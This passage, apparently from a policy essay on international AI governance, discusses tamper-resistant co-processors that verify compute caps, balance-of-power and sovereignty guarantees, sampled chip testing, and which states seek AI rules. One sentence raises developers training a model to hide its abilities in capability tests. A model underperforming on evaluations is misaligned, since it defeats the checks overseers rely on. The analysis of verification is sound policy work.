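Another proposal would use hardware to verify that a developer was following the rules without exposing its secrets. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor that would sit beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could block forbidden computations. It could also confirm, for instance, that a training run had stayed under an agreed amount of computing, while keeping the model private.

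Rivals could use this hardware to offer each other two kinds of guarantee. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead, perhaps by capping training runs, requiring leaders to share access to their models or letting rivals veto a new advance. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader advance but commit it not to threaten other states' survival, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer a sovereignty guarantee and laggards to prefer a balance-of-power guarantee.

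The laggard has good reason to hold out, because if it accepts a sovereignty guarantee and the leader later finds a new way to defeat its nuclear forces, it will be too weak to demand much. Hardware could reduce this commitment problem if changing the chips' rules required digital signatures from all or most of the participants. The leader could then no longer escape the rules just by changing its mind. It could still make ordinary chips and leave gradually, but its rivals would have time to respond. In Powell's model, slowing a power shift can make peace possible.

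Both governments would have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which the company denied. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the security parts jointly, or having each bloc supply a processor and locking the chip if the two processors give different results. International monitors would watch the factories and test a sample of finished devices, for example one in every thousand.

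| Compromised devices | Chance that testing includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Sampling might therefore catch a large cheating programme, but stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, so other checks would have to guard against theft. Chips that developers already own would also need separate monitoring, because they lack the new hardware.

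Even with perfect hardware, a fixed cap on computing would not freeze the balance of power. If better methods made each chip three times as productive every year, as the earlier calculation of the gap between the United States and China assumed, the cap would allow nine times as much effective compute after two years. A state that kept its best methods secret could also pull ahead under an equal cap. Capping the abilities that models show in tests would address this more directly, but developers might train a model to hide its abilities. A guarantee about nuclear deterrents would be harder still, because it might require monitoring much of a country's scientific research.

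### Who asks for rules?

One simple theory is that countries ahead in a technology refuse rules on it, while countries that are behind ask for them. American policy on nuclear arms fits this theory well. The United States wants to limit Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, an area where Russia is ahead, but still refuses to limit missile defence, including its planned Golden Dome system, which Russia and China have jointly condemned. On AI, the United States under Trump also rejects international regulation, while China and many weaker countries call for human control of the technology.

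Other cases fit poorly.

| State or group | Position | What it wants | Does the theory fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States on AI, 2023–2024 | Ahead | Voluntary international rules | No |
| United States on AI, 2025–2026 | Ahead | No global regulation, but an incident channel with China | Mostly |
| China on nuclear arms | Behind and catching up | No limits on itself until the leaders cut theirs | Only if the leaders cut first |
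| Russia on autonomous weapons | Behind in advanced AI | No binding rules | No |
| Austria and many Latin American states | Far behind in military AI | Binding rules | Yes |

The contrast between the first two rows is the clearest evidence that a country's position in the balance of power does not fully explain its policy. In 2023 the Biden administration signed the Bletchley declaration and issued a declaration on responsible military AI, which dozens of countries endorsed. The United States was ahead then and still is, so the change of government explains its harder line better than any change in power. However, Biden's rules were voluntary and did not require the United States to give up its lead.

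The war in Ukraine, where Russia uses drones with target recognition, helps explain its opposition. China refuses nuclear limits because it expects to gain by waiting. By the same reasoning, China should want a cap on compute if it expects to remain short of chips for years, but Xi has instead asked for looser chip controls. He may hope to catch up, or he may consider the chips more useful than any cap.

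In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for shared rules, although both companies were ahead of nearly all their competitors. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification. A leader may therefore welcome rules that weaker competitors would struggle to meet. The superpowers had a similar reason to support the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
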